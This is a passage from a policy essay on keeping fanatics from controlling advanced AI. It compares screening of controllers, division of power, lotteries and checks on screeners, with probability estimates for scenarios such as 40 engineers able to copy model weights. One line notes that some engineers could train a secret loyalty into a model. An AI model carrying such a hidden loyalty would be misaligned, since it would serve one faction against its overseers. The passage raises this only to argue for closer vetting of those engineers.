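The model uses the same p for every post, but controllers aren't a random sample of humanity. Competition for power might attract dangerous people or favor them once they apply.

The evidence for this is mostly about dark traits. In an analysis by Nai and Toros (2020), experts rated politicians with autocratic tendencies higher on such traits than other politicians. Althaus and Baumann, who cite the analysis, warn that the experts may have been biased. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders.

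Even a slight tendency for competition to favor a trait can noticeably raise the share of leaders with extreme scores. Suppose the trait follows a bell curve, and 2 percent of the population score high enough to be dangerous. If competition raised the average score among leaders by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 3.2 percent of them would score that high.

Whether dishonest people want public office seems to depend on the office. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had Indian students report dice rolls for money and found that those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that honest students were more drawn to public service. If the same holds for power, dividing it would lower p as well, because a post whose holder can't do much alone is less attractive to someone who wants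 to rule.

Nobody appears to have measured whether competition selects for fanatics. Althaus and co-authors observe in their essay that most fanatical rulers, including Lenin and Mao, took power through coups or revolutions, so a check on job applicants would never have reached them. Ordinary politics may work against fanatics, who find it hard to build coalitions with people they consider evil. The political scientist Lee Drutman, whom the essay cites, favors proportional representation partly because a party that demonizes all the others has trouble finding partners. This protection doesn't apply to the founder of an AI company, who needs no coalition.

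### Choosing people by lot

Some societies have chosen rulers by lot to avoid competition for power. In a footnote, Althaus and Baumann note that a ruler chosen this way is exactly as likely to be malevolent as a random member of the population. Drawing lots may be better than a fierce contest that rewards ruthlessness, but worse than a good selection process.

The same reasoning applies to fanaticism. If the essay's rough estimate is right, a single ruler chosen by lot would have a 6 to 12 percent chance of being a fanatic, which is alarming when that ruler would control a superintelligent AI. If nine people were chosen by lot and decisions required a majority, the chance of a fanatical majority would be much lower, between about 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 490.

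Choosing leaders by lot might also change how they behave. In *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020), Berger, Osterloh and colleagues put 864 students into groups of six. In some groups, the person with the best score on a general knowledge quiz became leader. In others, the leader was drawn by lot, either from all six members or from the three with the best scores. The leader then divided a sum of money and could split it evenly, take slightly more, or take much more at the others' expense.

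The researchers estimated that, among leaders who greatly overestimated their own quiz scores, 42 percent would choose a selfish split if they had won the quiz outright, compared with 32 percent after a pure lottery and 10 percent after a lottery among the top three. They suggest that winning a contest confirms such people's belief that they are exceptional, while knowing that luck played a part keeps them humble.

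But leaders who underestimated themselves showed the reverse pattern, with 55 percent choosing selfishly after the mixed method and 15 percent after the contest. Across all leaders the methods hardly differed, with 13 to 15 of the 48 leaders in each condition choosing selfishly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that leaders chosen by lot would behave better. It also did not test whether contests put more overconfident people in charge, and splitting about $130 among students is very different from controlling an army.

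Another experiment suggests that choosing leaders by lot may reduce competence less than one would expect. The University of Fribourg's *The strength of weak leaders* reports that teams with randomly chosen leaders answered questions as well as teams with competent leaders. Teams with self-confident leaders did worse, apparently because members trusted their leaders too much.

A better reason to use lots, judging from history, is that they make it hard for one faction to fill every seat. Venice chose its doge through alternating lotteries and votes. Politically powerful families corrupted appointments at the University of Basel until a 1718 law introduced lots. Candidates first had to prove their qualifications. If more than three qualified, a lottery sorted the professors into three groups, each group nominated one candidate by secret ballot, and a final lottery picked the winner. A family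 that wanted the post for a relative couldn't know which professors to bribe.

An AI company or regulator could choose outside keyholders similarly, by lottery from a large pool of people who had passed a conduct test. The lottery would protect the independence the model assumes, as long as no single movement controlled who entered the pool.

### Which posts still need screening

The two approaches work best together when many people have access to something dangerous. The next table shows the risk that a fanatic succeeds when 40 engineers at an AI company can copy its model weights, again assuming that the engineers are independent.

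| Rule for copying the weights | No screening (2% are fanatics) | With screening (0.45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any engineer can act alone | 55% | 17% |
| Any two engineers can act together | 19% | 1.4% |
| A lottery picks the second engineer for each request | 0.6% | 0.04% |

An ordinary two-person rule is much weaker here than you would expect from the earlier figure of 1 in 2,500, because any two fanatics among the 40 might find each other. Screening alone cuts the original risk to less than a third, the two-person rule alone cuts it to about a third, and both together cut it to about a fortieth. Picking the second engineer by lottery lowers the risk even more, as long as an honest engineer who gets a suspicious request ends the plot by refusing and reporting it.

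Some engineers could get around all these rules, such as those who maintain the approval software or who could train a secret loyalty into a model. Because these engineers can still act alone, they need the closest vetting, and a company should have very few of them.

The other people who need screening are those with the power to appoint, such as founders with voting control and trustees who elect a company's directors. If one of them is a fanatic, the other safeguards may all fail at once. A fitness test for them would therefore add more safety than the same test for an ordinary director with one vote in nine.

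People who hold one key among many need much less screening. It is probably enough to check their records for violence and fraud and to make sure they don't depend on the company or on one another, without asking about their beliefs.

Heads of government are the hardest case, because they appoint many other people who control advanced AI, but binding screening would overrule the voters. For them, most of the reduction in risk has to come from dividing power, for example by requiring the legislature's consent before a president can use military AI in certain ways.

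### Who checks the screeners

Screeners can be fanatics too, and a fanatical screener could approve allies and reject anyone who might stop them. Security staff have often breached the security they were supposed to provide. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

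A circle of checks works better than appointing a second body to screen the screeners, since someone would then have to screen that body too. In such a circle, the appeal court can overturn the screening panel's decisions, and the legislature can remove panel members for misconduct but can't decide cases itself.

A lottery would also help. The panel could have 30 qualified members, with nine drawn for each case shortly before it begins, so that a president or company would not know in advance whom to pressure. If six of the 30 belonged to one faction, the chance that they would form a majority of the nine is about 0.5 percent. A separate group could also rejudge a sample of old cases, with the names removed, to check whether the original panel had been fair.

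Even good screeners become careless if nothing ever goes wrong. In *Insiders pose highest risk to nuclear security*, an article from Stanford's CISAC research center, Sagan describes American programs for vetting nuclear workers as effective but imperfect, and warns that their success can make people complacent. One remedy is to occasionally give the panel a fictitious candidate whose file contains a serious warning sign and see whether the panel notices.

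### What would change the ranking

In the model, dividing power lowers the risk much more than screening does for decisions that people can be made to share. The size of the difference depends mainly on how often one fanatical movement captures a supposedly independent body. Screening a single controller leaves a risk of 0.45 percent, so a panel of nine is safer only if its chance of being captured is below that. Researchers could estimate the real rate of capture by listing courts, central banks and ruling committees since 1900 and counting how many came under the control of one movement. If the rate were more than about 1 in 220 over the relevant period, screening the people who make the appointments would deserve priority over adding seats.

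A much better test could also make screening lower the risk more than dividing power does. To make one controller as safe as two who must agree, a test that wrongly flags 10 percent of non-fanatics would have to catch about 98 percent of fanatics, including those trying to cheat. No existing measure is close to that accurate.

Evidence about attack and defense matters most for deciding whether to spread access to the technology itself. If trials showed that a small team with a capable open model could cause mass deaths despite well-equipped defenders, the safest policy would be to limit access to a few holders and screen them closely. If defenders with equal access kept stopping such attacks, wide access would look much safer, and screening would matter mainly for the few people who could still act before others could respond.
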